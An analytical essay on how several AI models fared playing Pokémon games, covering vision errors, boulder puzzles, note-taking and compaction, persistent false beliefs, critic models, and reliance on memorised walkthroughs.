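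### One key in Silph Co.

To get through Silph Co., the player needs the Card Key, which opens the locked doors. It lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. The game draws items on the ground as small balls, and the harness labeled them in text as characters or items.

By this time, Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless, more firmly than any other Claude model had. It usually failed to see them at all, and on the rare occasions when it noticed the key, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It searched the building's floors repeatedly for weeks, but there were so many that it could not keep track of what it had found on each. It eventually picked up the key, for no reason that viewers could identify.

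Opus 4.5's long delay in Silph Co. came from a mistaken belief about an object. Many players habitually pick up every visible item, which takes a few steps each time. If Opus 4.5 had done the same, it would have picked up the key the first time it came across it.

Opus 4.5 searched the Safari Zone much better. It covered the area fairly systematically, kept notes on where it had been, and found Surf in a reasonable number of steps. It left the gold teeth on the ground nearby, although it had mentioned them earlier, and had to come back for them much later, but it used its notes to get there quickly. In Silph Co., it was also systematic about the floors, but it had ruled out the thing it was searching for.

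### The barriers in Pokémon Mansion

Every switch in Pokémon Mansion toggles the whole building between the same two arrangements of barriers. The player is in effect exploring two mazes and can move between them only at a switch.

In an invented example, Claude finds the east corridor shut and notes that it is a dead end. Claude then presses a switch on another floor, which opens the corridor and makes the note wrong. If Claude presses a switch again, the note becomes right again. To be useful, the note would have to include how the switches were set when Claude wrote it, and Claude would have to know how they are set now.

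Opus 4.5 failed to connect the switches it pressed with the barriers that opened and shut, and it kept making mistakes and writing them down. It eventually found the gym key, but viewers thought it had done so by chance rather than by solving the puzzle.

The puzzle is small, even though the delay was long. Its two arrangements only double the number of places to keep track of, which is manageable for anyone who writes down the state of the switches. Gemini's truth table in Pokémon Crystal was the right kind of record for a harder version of this problem. Opus 4.6 must have handled the Mansion far better than Opus 4.5, since it needed only about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road.

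### Why pushing boulders blindly takes so long

In Victory Road, the player can push boulders but not pull them, so to move one onto a switch, the player must first get to the side opposite the direction it should go.

An invented room, simpler than the real ones, shows what this involves. It is six tiles wide and five deep, with walls all around, and tile (1, 1) is in the top left corner. A boulder is on (3, 3), the player is just left of it on (2, 3), and the switch is on (5, 2). Counting a push as one move, the solution takes five moves:

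1. Push right twice. The boulder is now on (5, 3) and the player on (4, 3).
2. Walk down to (4, 4), then right to (5, 4). The player is now below the boulder.
3. Push up once. The boulder is on the switch.

One more push up would move the boulder to (5, 1), against the top wall. The player couldn't get above it to push it back down, so the boulder could only slide along the wall. The player would have to leave and start over.

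Even in a small, empty room with one boulder, a player who doesn't know where the switch is has 29 tiles to try besides the one where the boulder starts. Twelve of the room's tiles, including the starting one, are away from the walls, and the player can push the boulder freely among them. A boulder pushed into a corner stays there, so each attempt can test only one corner, and checking the whole room may take four attempts.

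The search grows quickly with more boulders. With one boulder, there are 30 × 29 = 870 ways to place the player and boulder in the room. With two identical boulders there are 12,180, and with three there are 109,620. A program can still search these easily because it records every arrangement it has tried and never repeats one. A language model has to keep that record in its notes or recent history, and can easily lose it at compaction. If it does, it may repeat the same pushes indefinitely. Longer solutions are then especially hard to find by chance. If every push could go in any of four directions, there would be 64 sequences of three pushes and about a trillion of 20.

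*Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (2012) proves that Pokémon maps can be difficult for a computer to solve even without boulders, using mazes of trainers who block the player's path. But those mazes can be any size, and the caves in the actual games are small, so computational difficulty does not explain why the models failed.

Trying every tile therefore took Opus 4.6 far too long after the first puzzle, and after many failures it started to doubt that there was a switch. A player who knows where the switch is can skip most of this search. In the invented room, that player has one possible target instead of 29.

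### How Dig made things worse

A model stuck in a cave can use Dig to leave immediately, but it loses its place, and in Victory Road the boulders also reset.

Giving up delays the model more when it has to redo earlier work. Suppose a cave has five puzzles and the model has an even chance of solving each one before it gives up. If giving up only means trying the same puzzle again, the model needs 10 tries on average. If it digs its way out each time and has to redo the earlier puzzles, it needs 62, the average number of coin tosses it takes to get five heads in a row. These numbers are invented, but they show why an easy exit can slow the model down so much.

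Claude often could not repeat a puzzle it had already solved, which a person could do from memory in a few minutes, because compaction had deleted the steps in which it found the solution. Dig also set Claude back a lot in Mt. Moon, which has no boulders. In April 2025, *Research Notes* described the Claude stream as stuck in a loop there. Claude had entered the cave, got lost, had its Diglett dig it out and gone back in more than 100 times.

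Because Opus 4.7 never had a Pokémon that knew Dig, it had to stay in Victory Road or walk out. Viewers disagree about how much this helped. One called the move "kryptonite" for the earlier Claude models. Another thought Dig would only have wasted some of Opus 4.7's time, because the model wrote good notes on the boulder puzzles and quickly solved each one several times, even when it didn't need to. With a written solution, solving a puzzle again no longer depends on luck, so Dig would probably have hurt Opus 4.7 much less than the models before it, though it might still have added days to the run.

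### Could Opus 4.6 see the switches?

According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 struggled in Victory Road because they could not see the switches. Opus 4.7 had vision good enough to see them, and it finished the game.

A viewer who commented on the essay disagreed, recalling that Opus 4.6, and probably Opus 4.5, noticed that the tile looked different and considered what it might be. Opus 4.6 often mistook the switch for an item and ignored it, as it did most items. At other times it called the switch "floor decoration". Occasionally it guessed that it was a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It also wrote a note on what switches looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

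The viewer thought the main failure was that Opus 4.6 didn't think to look for the one walkable tile that looked different from the rest before it started pushing boulders. It sometimes mentioned the idea, then got distracted by a ladder and went back to trying random positions or bumping into walls in case they hid a door. The different tile is an obvious place to put a boulder, even for a child who doesn't know in advance what a switch looks like. The viewer conceded that visual memory was part of the problem, since Opus 4.6 didn't remember what an item looks like, as a child who had got that far would.

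The viewer's account seems closer to the truth. If Opus 4.6 called the switch decoration, it must have noticed something there. The account also fits what happened in Celadon City, where Opus 4.5 saw the tree on one pass but not on another. And a commenter on *Research Notes* found that when a model was told a feature was on the screen, such as the red mat at an exit, it often began to see and use it, even though it wasn't told where the feature was and the picture was no sharper.

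However, a model can see a tile without seeing it clearly enough to recognize it. Opus 4.6 may have seen only a vague circle, whereas Opus 4.7, which Anthropic says takes in images at a higher resolution, may have seen something that looked like a button. In that case, better vision would have solved the problem. One could test this by showing Opus 4.6 single screenshots from Victory Road, outside the game, and asking which floor tile looks different. If it could answer reliably, it spent months in the cave mainly because it did not look for a tile that stood out.

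Opus 4.7 also had trouble that vision can't explain. In one puzzle, the switch was to the left, and its position was in both the model's notes and its stored screenshots. The model still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

### Three models in one harness

The tests in *Research Notes* are useful here because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 played in essentially the same harness. By the end of the tests, the harness wrote coordinates on the screenshot and coloured impassable tiles red, walkable tiles cyan and characters maroon. A critic model advised the playing model, which could attach permanent labels to places on the map.

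All three models saw poorly even with these aids. In the first bedroom, they usually headed straight for the bed or a plant, confident that it was the staircase, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions or more until they found the real stairs by accident. They confused characters with items. They also mistook open ground for buildings and walked up and down looking for the door. Claude, standing in tall grass in Viridian Forest, drew a map that showed almost solid forest.

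Gemini was more likely than Claude to notice Pokémon Centers and the red mats that mark exits. In one run, o3 spotted the staircase at the start and walked right to it, but it then got stuck at the front door and later at the table with the first Pokémon because it misjudged their positions by a few tiles.

The tests also suggest that the models had problems beyond vision. Even when the tester replaced the screenshot with a map of walls and walkable tiles taken from the game's memory, the models couldn't produce a usable map of an area. Their maps often had inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions. None of the three could navigate much further than a straight line, even with the coordinates explained in the prompt. The models also made up a location when no text label gave them one, and they sometimes rejected the label as wrong until the prompt stated that it came directly from the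 game and they had to trust it.

The harness could mark visited tiles in blue to push Claude towards new ones, but this had little effect. The tester then told Claude to use the marks for a "depth-first search", a standard programming method which means following one path as far as it goes, then returning to the last junction and taking an untried path. Claude searched Viridian Forest credibly for a while, but lost confidence just short of the exit. It could already use a suitable search method, but had not applied it to the forest until told to.

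The tester kept changing the harness, and the tests cover only the opening of the game. The tester stopped there to avoid paying for Mt. Moon, which might have taken Claude 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500 to cross. The evidence for poor vision is still strong, because the errors were frequent and all three models made them. The models' ranking is less certain. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says Opus 4.7 finally has vision comparable to Gemini's a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a test in which Gemini's vision was only somewhat better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

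### What changed with Opus 4.7

Besides seeing better, Opus 4.7 imagined objects near its goal much less often than Opus 4.5 and noticed sooner when something wasn't working. It also understood that trainers challenge any player who walks into their line of sight, and it could avoid those it saw on the screen. Earlier Claude models had treated these fights as random.

Opus 4.7's readiness to try something else helped it within puzzles, but could waste time when it led the model to leave a dungeon. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch Flash, the move that lights up the cave. Flash is useful to a human player, but Opus 4.7 didn't need it because the harness marked the walkable tiles even in the dark. One viewer thought it would have done better to keep going. It also left other dungeons that it could have solved without leaving, and lost time walking back to them.

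The remaining mistakes were more often about what things meant. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past a Pokémon Center with "Poké" on its sign because its roof was blue, like the roofs of shops in later games. When it reached the shop, it checked a stored screenshot and worked out that the other building was probably the Pokémon Center. It could see the trees that Cut removes, but didn't always realise that it could cut them. In Silph Co., it found the Card Key without the weeks of searching that Opus 4.5 had needed, but then mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out where to use the key. It gave up, did something else, and opened the door when it came back.

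## How do models remember over weeks of play, and why do false beliefs last?

In the third week of a run, a model can use only the latest stretch of play, which may cover a few minutes or a few hours, and whatever text remains from earlier. Many of the delays in Mt. Moon, Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion grew longer because this text was incomplete or wrong.

A harness can't simply keep everything, because the history would soon outgrow the model's context window. In the logs quoted in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu's blog post about having Claude Fable 5 play from screenshots, a typical step added about 1,070 tokens to the history. Claude's context window held 200,000 tokens in early 2025, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, Liu's blog post about the first weeks of the stream. At Hu's rate, it would have filled up in fewer than 200 steps. The 36,801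 steps of Gemini's second run through Pokémon Blue would come to about 39 million tokens at that rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in little more than one million. Gemini's real total was probably higher, because Hu's harness sends no map or game-state text.

A larger context window would solve only part of the problem. Gemini started repeating old actions long before its window was full. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed little sign of recalling anything more than a few messages back, although its context still held much more.

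### What survives compaction

On the early Claude stream, the harness compacted the history when it passed a set number of turns. It asked Claude for a detailed summary, deleted the history, and put the summary at the start of the new one as Claude's own first message. Claude also kept separate notes, which Liu describes as a knowledge base with sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory. Claude could add to, edit or delete from these notes at any time, and the harness sent the whole knowledge base with every request.

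Gemini's harness in 2025 summarised the history and later condensed the summaries, so a detail from early in the run could be lost in either round of shortening. Gemini also kept a list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals, and plans for emergencies, preparation, exploration and the make-up of its party. A goal stayed on the list until Gemini changed it, even if Gemini had long since forgotten the reason for it.

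Hu's harness is the simplest. It keeps at most 20 steps of history, then replaces them with a summary written by the model. The model also has one page of notes, which it can only change by rewriting the whole page, so it must choose what to keep at every update. Hu provided no headings for the notes, and Fable 5 made up its own, including ones for its team, its items and critical facts.

In all three designs, the stored text is the model's interpretation of what it saw. If the model took a house for a shop, the notes will mention a shop, and the model no longer has the picture it would need to correct them. Gemini's map avoided this problem by recording each tile's type from the emulator's memory, so Gemini couldn't misread a wall and store the mistake there. Claude Opus 4.7 could store screenshots, which let it look at a picture again and correct a misreading. *A year late, Claude finally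 beats Pokémon* says the stored screenshots helped with things Opus 4.7 had failed to write down, but probably didn't decide the run. Neither kind of record helps much with a question like what a guard wants, which doesn't show up on a map.

### What better notes look like

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), an article for developers, compares the notes of two Claude models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had treated its memory as a transcript, writing down what characters told it whether or not it mattered. Two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. In the one that Anthropic prints, the model wrote that Weedle is poisonous and Caterpie isn't, and called this crucial for future encounters.

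Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into directories. In one file, it recorded lessons from its own failures. One lesson was to knock out a Bellsprout quickly, before it could put the party to sleep. Another was that the bag holds 20 items. It also noted that entering a maze of spin tiles from a different row leads to a different place, so the player should try every entry. Opus 4.5 had lacked this last lesson in the Rocket Hideout, where it kept heading toward its goal.

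The notes clearly differ in quality, but it's hard to tell how much they contributed to the badges. Better play also produces better notes, because a model stuck in the second town has little to write about. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the two models had the same harness. Opus 4.6 evidently had more freedom than Opus 4 and handled it well. Hershey had limited Opus 4 to a single notes file on the public stream.

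Anthropic has published better-controlled results from outside Pokémon. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of information search, a folder for notes raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%. The folder probably accounts for the gain, since the model was the same both times. On the related BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% no matter how much compaction Anthropic allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models are also better at searching, but Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that it gained nothing from its own summaries.

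Viewers of the Claude stream noticed a similar change between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a lot of notes but rarely referred to them in its reasoning, and people in the chat used to guess which parts, if any, it would read this time. The notes were in its context at every step, so the harness was not the problem. Opus 4.5 mentioned recent events often enough that it seemed to remember the last 15 minutes.

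A short note can keep a model from repeating a mistake. Early in Hu's run, Fable 5 walked into a ledge north of the first town and tried to climb it. It then searched along the ledge, found a gap, and wrote down that the player can cross ledges only downward and should use the gaps. The note remained through dozens of summaries, and Fable 5 never tried to climb a ledge again.

### Deleting the wrong note

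A model with limited space for notes has to delete some of them, and it can't predict which it will need. According to a viewer's comment on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Opus 4.6 deleted its note on what a boulder switch looks like while tidying its files in Victory Road. If the account is right, that note held the solution to the model's biggest problem. The viewer was writing from memory and gives no step numbers.

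This could happen because a line about a floor tile's appearance seems less important than a list of the party's moves, particularly when the model has just finished a puzzle and has no information that several more are coming.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a worse deletion in Mt. Moon. After its whole party fainted, it reappeared at the Pokémon Center near the cave and concluded that it had got through. Engadget reports that it then deleted all its notes on the cave and had to go back in without them. It deleted them because of a false belief about its progress, not a lack of space, and the deletion removed the evidence that might have corrected that belief.

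Keeping everything can also cause problems. One viewer noticed that Claude tended to go to places its notes mentioned often. When it was lost, these were usually the places it had already searched.

### How a guess turns into a fact

Most mistakes in the notes do little harm. Liu reproduces a page on which Claude recorded that it was at the door of Cerulean City's Pokémon Center and gave the building's coordinates, but Claude was in front of an ordinary house. A few steps later it tried to go in, nothing happened, and it realized its mistake.

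Other mistakes last for days. In an invented example, the model is standing at a door while the last line of a conversation is still open on the screen.

1. The model presses up three times. The character doesn't move, because the game ignores directions while text is open. The model overlooks the text and concludes that the door is locked.
2. It writes "north door locked, need key" in its notes and adds finding the key to its goals.
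3. Compaction deletes the screenshots. The new summary mentions the locked door as well, so the claim now stands in three places, and the open text box in none.
4. A day later, the model reads the claim in all three places. It can't tell that they all go back to the same three button presses.
5. It searches the building and meets a man who mentions a key to some other door. It notes that he has confirmed the plan. Back at the door, it stands one tile too far to the left, walks into the wall, and adds "confirmed locked".

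The claim now seems far better supported than when the model first wrote it down, though the model has never properly tried the door. Google's researchers call false information that has spread through a model's goals and summaries in this way "context poisoning", and report that it can take a very long time to undo. One reason is probably that correcting a single copy isn't enough. If the model fixes its notes but not its goal, the next summary may bring the mistake back.

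The belief about the false Pokémon Center is also easier to disprove than the one about the locked door. A model that walks up to a house and can't get in has a clear result within seconds, but a model looking for a key can always explain its failure by supposing that the key is somewhere else.

### Beliefs that lasted

| What the model believed | Model | What was actually the case | How long it lasted |
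|---|---|---|---|
| The guard wants tea | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pokémon Blue has no tea | Many hours, on several occasions |
| A gatehouse leads to Route 5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It needed to cut a tree, according to Futurism | Not reported |
| Fainting had got it through Mt. Moon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Fainting returns the player to the last Pokémon Center | Not reported |
| "All movement directions fail" | A small local model | Probably a wall or an open menu | Over 1,800 steps |

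In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In FireRed, the 2004 remake, he wants an item called Tea. Gemini was playing Blue but followed the remake's version. It searched for the tea for many hours, and at other times it tried to give the guard tea that it didn't have. Blue has no such item, but no single failed search could show that. Gemini also pursued its goals very persistently, which helped it carry out errands that took thousands of steps but also kept it looking for the tea.

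The same guard may also have given Gemini the idea that walking into a house and out again might make a guard blocking the way move. Google's researchers call such plans obviously nonsensical to a human, and attribute them to the poisoned context, which they say led the model to ignore common sense.

Claude's search for a gatehouse is less well documented. Futurism reported that while Claude was looking for the way from Cerulean City to Route 5, it ruled out one location after another and repeatedly said it had to find the "gatehouse". Elimination works only if the right answer is among the options, and Claude was apparently eliminating places where a gatehouse might be, so it had no reason to consider a tree. Futurism's account is based on the reasoning shown on the stream and doesn't say whether the gatehouse was also in Claude's notes. Claude may have made it up anew each time from what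 it half remembered about the game.

A model can also keep pursuing a goal it has already completed. After dozens of hours in Cerulean City, Claude got through the house that leads out, then jumped down a ledge and trapped itself in the city again. It was trying to reach a character outside the gym, to whom it had almost certainly spoken already, according to GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red*. Unlike a person, Claude needed a written note to know that the conversation was over.

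Both Claude and Gemini came to use fainting as a way to travel. The belief that this works is particularly hard to shake because fainting does move the player. Claude let its party faint to get out of Mt. Moon and ended up outside, which looked like success unless it checked which side of the mountain it was on. Google's researchers link Gemini's use of the tactic to context poisoning and point out that it costs half the player's money each time.

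The simplest case comes from an early test of Hu's harness with a small model running on a local computer. The model wrote in its notes that all movement directions fail. This may well have been true at that moment, for example if a menu was open and the buttons were moving a cursor instead of the character. But the model kept relying on the note over the live screen for more than 1,800 steps, until Hu gave up on the run. To avoid losing important information, Hu's harness sends the notes at every step and leaves them out of compaction, which preserved the false note about movement as well as Fable 5's note about ledges.

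This account of how a guess becomes a fact is partly inferred. Hu can point to the exact sentence that stopped the local model, but Google's researchers describe the poisoning without printing the notes, and nobody seems to have tested the mechanism directly. A developer could easily do so by saving the game while a model is stuck, then running the model several times with the suspect sentence and several times with it removed everywhere it occurs. If the model got out much sooner without the sentence, the sentence was the cause; if it stayed stuck either way, the cause would be poor vision or a bad search method.

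### Seeing the goal where it isn't

Expectations can also cause the misreading that starts a false belief. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Opus 4.5 became much more likely to see things that weren't there when it was close to where it expected its goal to be. After hours of looking for the lift in the Rocket Hideout, it mistook some tables for the lift and announced that it had found it. At another spot, it mistook a grey wall for the lift. The real lift was close by, and the model had seen and recognised it earlier.

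A false note may therefore lead to a second one. A model that goes to the wrong place looking for something in particular is more likely to think it has found it and to record that mistake too.

This is a viewer's impression, and a simpler explanation could account for some of it. A model searching for a lift spends many steps near where the lift should be and mentions lifts in most of them, so viewers will see most of its mistakes about lifts there. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing mistakes per step near the goal and away from it. The green boxes that Opus 4.5 mistook for arrow tiles are better evidence than the lift, because it made that mistake mainly near its goal.

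### What developers tried

Critic models were supposed to catch assumptions that the playing model no longer checked. Claude's critic reviewed the notes, while Gemini's reviewed the gameplay.

A critic can catch a loop or a contradiction by reading the notes, since the evidence is in the text. Claude's critic ended the 69 hours in Mt. Moon this way. A critic is much less useful against a false statement that fits everything else in the notes. Gemini's critic received the same context as the player, so a summary containing false information misled them both, and some of Gemini's false objectives came from the critic itself. When Claude's critic claimed that Oddish couldn't learn Cut, it was relying on its own faulty knowledge of the game, and the player had no reason to trust the critic's knowledge less than its own.

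Opus 4.7 finished the game after Hershey had removed the critic, so it evidently didn't need one. The critic may still have helped 3.7 Sonnet, which was much worse at noticing its own loops. But developers tend to use the same model as both player and critic, so a weak player usually gets a weak critic. In the Emerald experiments, the smallest Gemini model played worse when a second instance edited its notes.

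**Treating notes as guesses.** After the local model failed, Hu added a paragraph to the instructions: "Your notes are your own past guesses, not ground truth." Hu also instructed the model to look at the screen afresh and try one concrete action if its notes described the game as frozen or the player as stuck.

By contrast, the instructions in the early Claude harness included reminders not to trust Claude's own knowledge and to use the knowledge base, according to Anthropic's description, quoted by Liu. This was reasonable protection against half-remembered walkthroughs, but it gave extra authority to whatever Claude had written down, including its mistakes.

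Fable 5 won a badge under Hu's rule without getting stuck on a false note for long. However, qingze reports no run of Fable 5 without the rule, and Fable 5 is a far stronger model than the one that failed. Fable 5 sometimes retested walls it should have remembered, possibly because of the rule, though models also did this without any such instruction.

A better rule might apply only to claims that something is impossible or doesn't exist, because these stop the model from trying whatever would correct them. It would also help if the model recorded how it knows each claim. One of Opus 4.6's notes lists a wall as solid and gives the floor, the row, the range of columns it had tested and the step number, all of which a later reader can check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's note that it had thoroughly confirmed there were no passages in the eastern wall of Mt. Moon included no details it could check, and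 it kept testing the wall anyway.

For Gemini's second run, Zhang added an instruction telling the model it was new to the game. Google's researchers think this worked at least in part, since Gemini avoided several of its earlier false objectives. The instruction can't help with mistakes that start with a misread screen.

**Clearing the context.** In an article on long-running software agents, Anthropic distinguishes compaction from a reset. A reset deletes the whole context and starts a fresh agent with only a written handover of the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled, and compaction alone didn't prevent this. The problem disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic says the resets were then no longer useful.

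A false belief is a different problem, and a reset seems less promising for it. If the old agent has a false belief about the gatehouse, it will include that belief in the handover, and the new agent will have even less evidence against it. Deleting the notes as well would remove the mistake, but also everything the model had learned. Hershey in effect did this when he ended the first public run, in which nearly all the notes were false.

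Leaving a problem for a while may work better, as it seemed to for Opus 4.5 at the gym in Celadon City. By the time it came back and found the tree, compaction had removed its earlier attempts from the context, but it still had its notes on the rest of the game. Finding the tree may have been luck.

### Do newer models leave loops sooner?

People who have watched several Claude models agree that they do. Hershey had already noticed it with 3.7 Sonnet. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports the same improvement in Opus 4.5, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports it in Opus 4.7. Both essays say the improvement is hard to quantify. The later one adds that Opus 4.7 seemed a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6, so the trend may not hold for every pair of models.

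The runs seem to contradict this at first, since Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in the Pokémon Mansion, longer than any earlier Claude model had spent anywhere, and Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road. This is partly because they had reached harder places than their predecessors, but the length of the loops probably explains more. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* attributes the improvement to a better ability to notice repeated events within the context window. If the model walks into the same wall five times in ten minutes, all five attempts are still in that window. But if it searches eleven floors over two days and then starts again from the bottom, the first search is no longer in the window, and only the notes can show that it has been there before.

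So the newer models may have got much better at short loops and only somewhat better at long ones. This would fit both Opus 4.5's quick trip through Mt. Moon, a fairly small cave, and its weeks in Silph Co., where it kept checking the same floors.

Opus 4.5 often escaped the long loops without noticing them. *Claude Plays Pokemon: Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, an essay from early 2026, found that the improvement in leaving loops largely held up after 230,000 steps, but attributed most of Opus 4.5's progress to persistence where a person would have given up. One viewer wondered whether models need something like boredom, which drives human players to run around and touch everything. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* suggests that Claude is patient because it doesn't remember enough to get bored. If so, its poor memory trapped it in Silph Co. for weeks but also kept it looking until it picked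 up the key.

The closest thing to a measurement is one viewer's plot of when each model entered and left every dungeon. Opus 4.7 was more likely than the earlier models to leave a dungeon for other tasks and finish it later. This confirms that it changed plans more readily, but not that the changes were good, and the viewer thought many of them wasted time.

Researchers could settle the question from logs with fairly little work. For each model, they could count how many times it tried the same action in the same place before trying a different one, with separate counts for repeats within one context window and repeats across a compaction. On most of the streams, the harness already records the model's position at every step, so most of the work would be deciding what counts as a different action.

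## How much do the models play from memorised walkthroughs?

Kanto, the region of Pokémon Red, Blue and FireRed, is one of the best-documented places in video games. Fans have published guides, wikis and speedrun notes about it since the 1990s, and developers have almost certainly trained their language models on many of these. When a model finds its way across Kanto, it may be using the screen, a partly memorised guide, or both. Which one it uses matters to anyone using these runs to predict how a model would do in a place nobody has written about.

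Remembering walkthroughs is not enough to finish the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could name the gym leaders in order before it started, but it won only three badges. A newer model with better vision may make more use of the same knowledge, so memory could matter more now than it did in 2025.

### What the models remember

According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, later Claude models knew the order of the main events, roughly where the exits of some dungeons are, and the general location of the HMs. The essay also says Claude knew the Secret Key was on the fifth floor of Silph Co. This must mean the Card Key, since the Secret Key is in the Pokémon Mansion, but it isn't clear whether the mistake is Claude's or the essay's.

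In its first run, Gemini remembered that it could leave Cerulean City by using Cut on a tree on the east side. That memory only narrowed the search to one side of the city. The labels on Gemini's map showed which tree to cut, and Claude had no such labels. The essay therefore oversimplifies when it says that memory alone got Gemini much further than Claude 3.5 (it probably means 3.7 Sonnet).

The models' memories of the games sometimes mislead them. The original Game Boy games have no colour, so the streams use modified versions that add it. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* names a patch that makes Blue look like the second generation of games. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, the blue roofs in the modified Cerulean City led every model, not just Opus 4.7, to mistake the Pokémon Center for the shop at first. Gemini made a similar mistake that set it back further when it spent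 a long time searching for tea that exists only in the remake.

The models seem to know little or nothing about how to solve individual puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in the Pokémon Mansion, although many guides explain which switches to press. One likely reason is that a fact such as "Surf is in the Safari Zone" fits in a sentence, while the solution to a maze depends on exact positions, which guides often show in a picture. Even a written solution helps only a player who can match its words to the tiles on the screen. A model that remembers the right floor in Silph Co. has far less to search, but still has to notice the key.

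### Naming the parcel before it appeared

The most detailed evidence comes from Hu, who blogs as qingze and had Claude Fable 5 play several Pokémon games in the summer of 2026 to check Anthropic's claim that the model had finished FireRed from screenshots alone. Hu used a vision-only harness, and the emulator kept running while Fable 5 was thinking. Hu capped the runs at 2,000 turns (the same as steps here).

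| Game | Turns | Cost | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | 2,000 | $73.50 | First badge at turn 1,785, then Route 3 |
| Crystal | 763, over several starts | Not reported | Route 29, the first road |
| Sapphire | 2,000 | $93.87 | First badge at about turn 1,110, then the second gym |
| Team Rocket Edition, a ROM hack | 2,000 | $113.44 | Middle of the first mission |

Hu had Fable 5 play FireRed on 13 July. It finished the game's first errand by turn 278, reached Pewter City by turn 1,381 and beat Brock, the first gym leader, by turn 1,785. By then the run had cost $65.40. The run supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, but models usually get stuck later.

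Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote a plan in its notes to beat the rival, go north to Viridian City, get "Oak's Parcel" from the shop, and take it back to Professor Oak in return for a Pokédex. The parcel did not appear in the game until turn 219. Fable 5 also predicted that the rival would pick Charmander, which he did on the next turn. On Route 3, it identified a trainer as the boy who opens with a line about shorts, and tried to recall which Pokémon he has.

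The text on the screen was in Chinese because Hu used a fan translation. Fable 5's notes and reasoning still contain the official English names hundreds of times, including "Viridian" 304 times.

The parcel is the best of this evidence. Hu could read only summaries of the reasoning, and a model's description of how it reached a decision may be inaccurate. But Fable 5 put the parcel's name in its notes long before it could have seen it on the screen, so it must have learned the name in training. (Hu's list of milestones dates the win over the rival to turn 72, before the rival had picked a Pokémon according to the quoted log. One of these numbers must be wrong, but an error of a few turns makes no difference here.)

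It is harder to tell how much time the knowledge saved. A player who has never heard of the parcel still gets it on the first visit to the shop. Remembering the map of Kanto probably helps more than remembering the plot, because a model that knows which way to go spends fewer turns exploring.

*Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* gives some support for this. Hu ran K3, a cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through the same game in the same harness. After 1,999 actions, K3 had no badge and was halfway through Viridian Forest, a point Fable 5 had reached at around action 700. Hu calls Fable 5's memory of Kanto "script-level" and K3's "outline-level". K3 did not know, for example, whether Oak's laboratory was to the north or south.

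However, K3 also predicted that the shop clerk would give it Oak's Parcel, so knowing about the parcel in advance doesn't explain why Fable 5 got further. K3 lost several hundred actions because, while rewriting its notes, it dropped the line recording that it had delivered the parcel, and it later went back to do the errand again. K3 may be a weaker player overall, with a poorer memory of Kanto as only one of its problems.

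### Stuck on the first road in Crystal

Hu also had Fable 5 play a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. In 763 turns, it never got past Route 29, the first road in the game. It knew it had to reach Cherrygrove City and run an errand for a man called Mr. Pokémon. It also worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them. It tested the gaps one by one and recorded which had failed. Hu concludes that Fable 5's fluency depends on how precisely it remembers a game rather than on how well it sees.

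The result is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The 763 turns cover three attempts, with the game restarted between them. Fable 5 replayed the opening each time and failed on the same road. The attempts averaged about 250 turns, not much more than the 219 it took in FireRed to cross Route 1 and get the parcel. Fable 5 also kept its notes between attempts, so if it had wrongly ruled out the right path in the first, the note would have misled it in the next two. The run ended because Hu's credit with Anthropic ran out.

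Hu rules out vision as the cause because both games were in Chinese and the model was the same, but FireRed's pictures are larger and more colourful than Crystal's. Guides to Crystal are also plentiful, so it isn't obvious why Fable 5 would have memorised that game so much less well. A plausible alternative is that it misread one piece of ground on Route 29 and could not recover from the error.

### Sapphire, with a different harness

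On 7 August, Hu ran Fable 5 on Pokémon Sapphire, a 2002 Game Boy Advance game set in the Hoenn region. Fable 5 remembered Hoenn well too. By turn 298, it had noted the route to the first gym and the type of Pokémon it would face there. At turn 539, before entering a wood on the way, it predicted a fight with a member of a criminal team and a scene with a researcher. Before the gym battle, its notes listed the events that would follow it, up to a boat trip with a Mr. Briney.

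Throughout the run, Fable 5's notes also misidentified the game as Pokémon Ruby, the companion version, which has different villains. Fable 5 never checked this against the screen, but it hedged by writing "Team Aqua/Magma" for the villains, so the mistake did little harm. Hu takes this as a sign that Fable 5 was confident about the order of events and less sure of the names.

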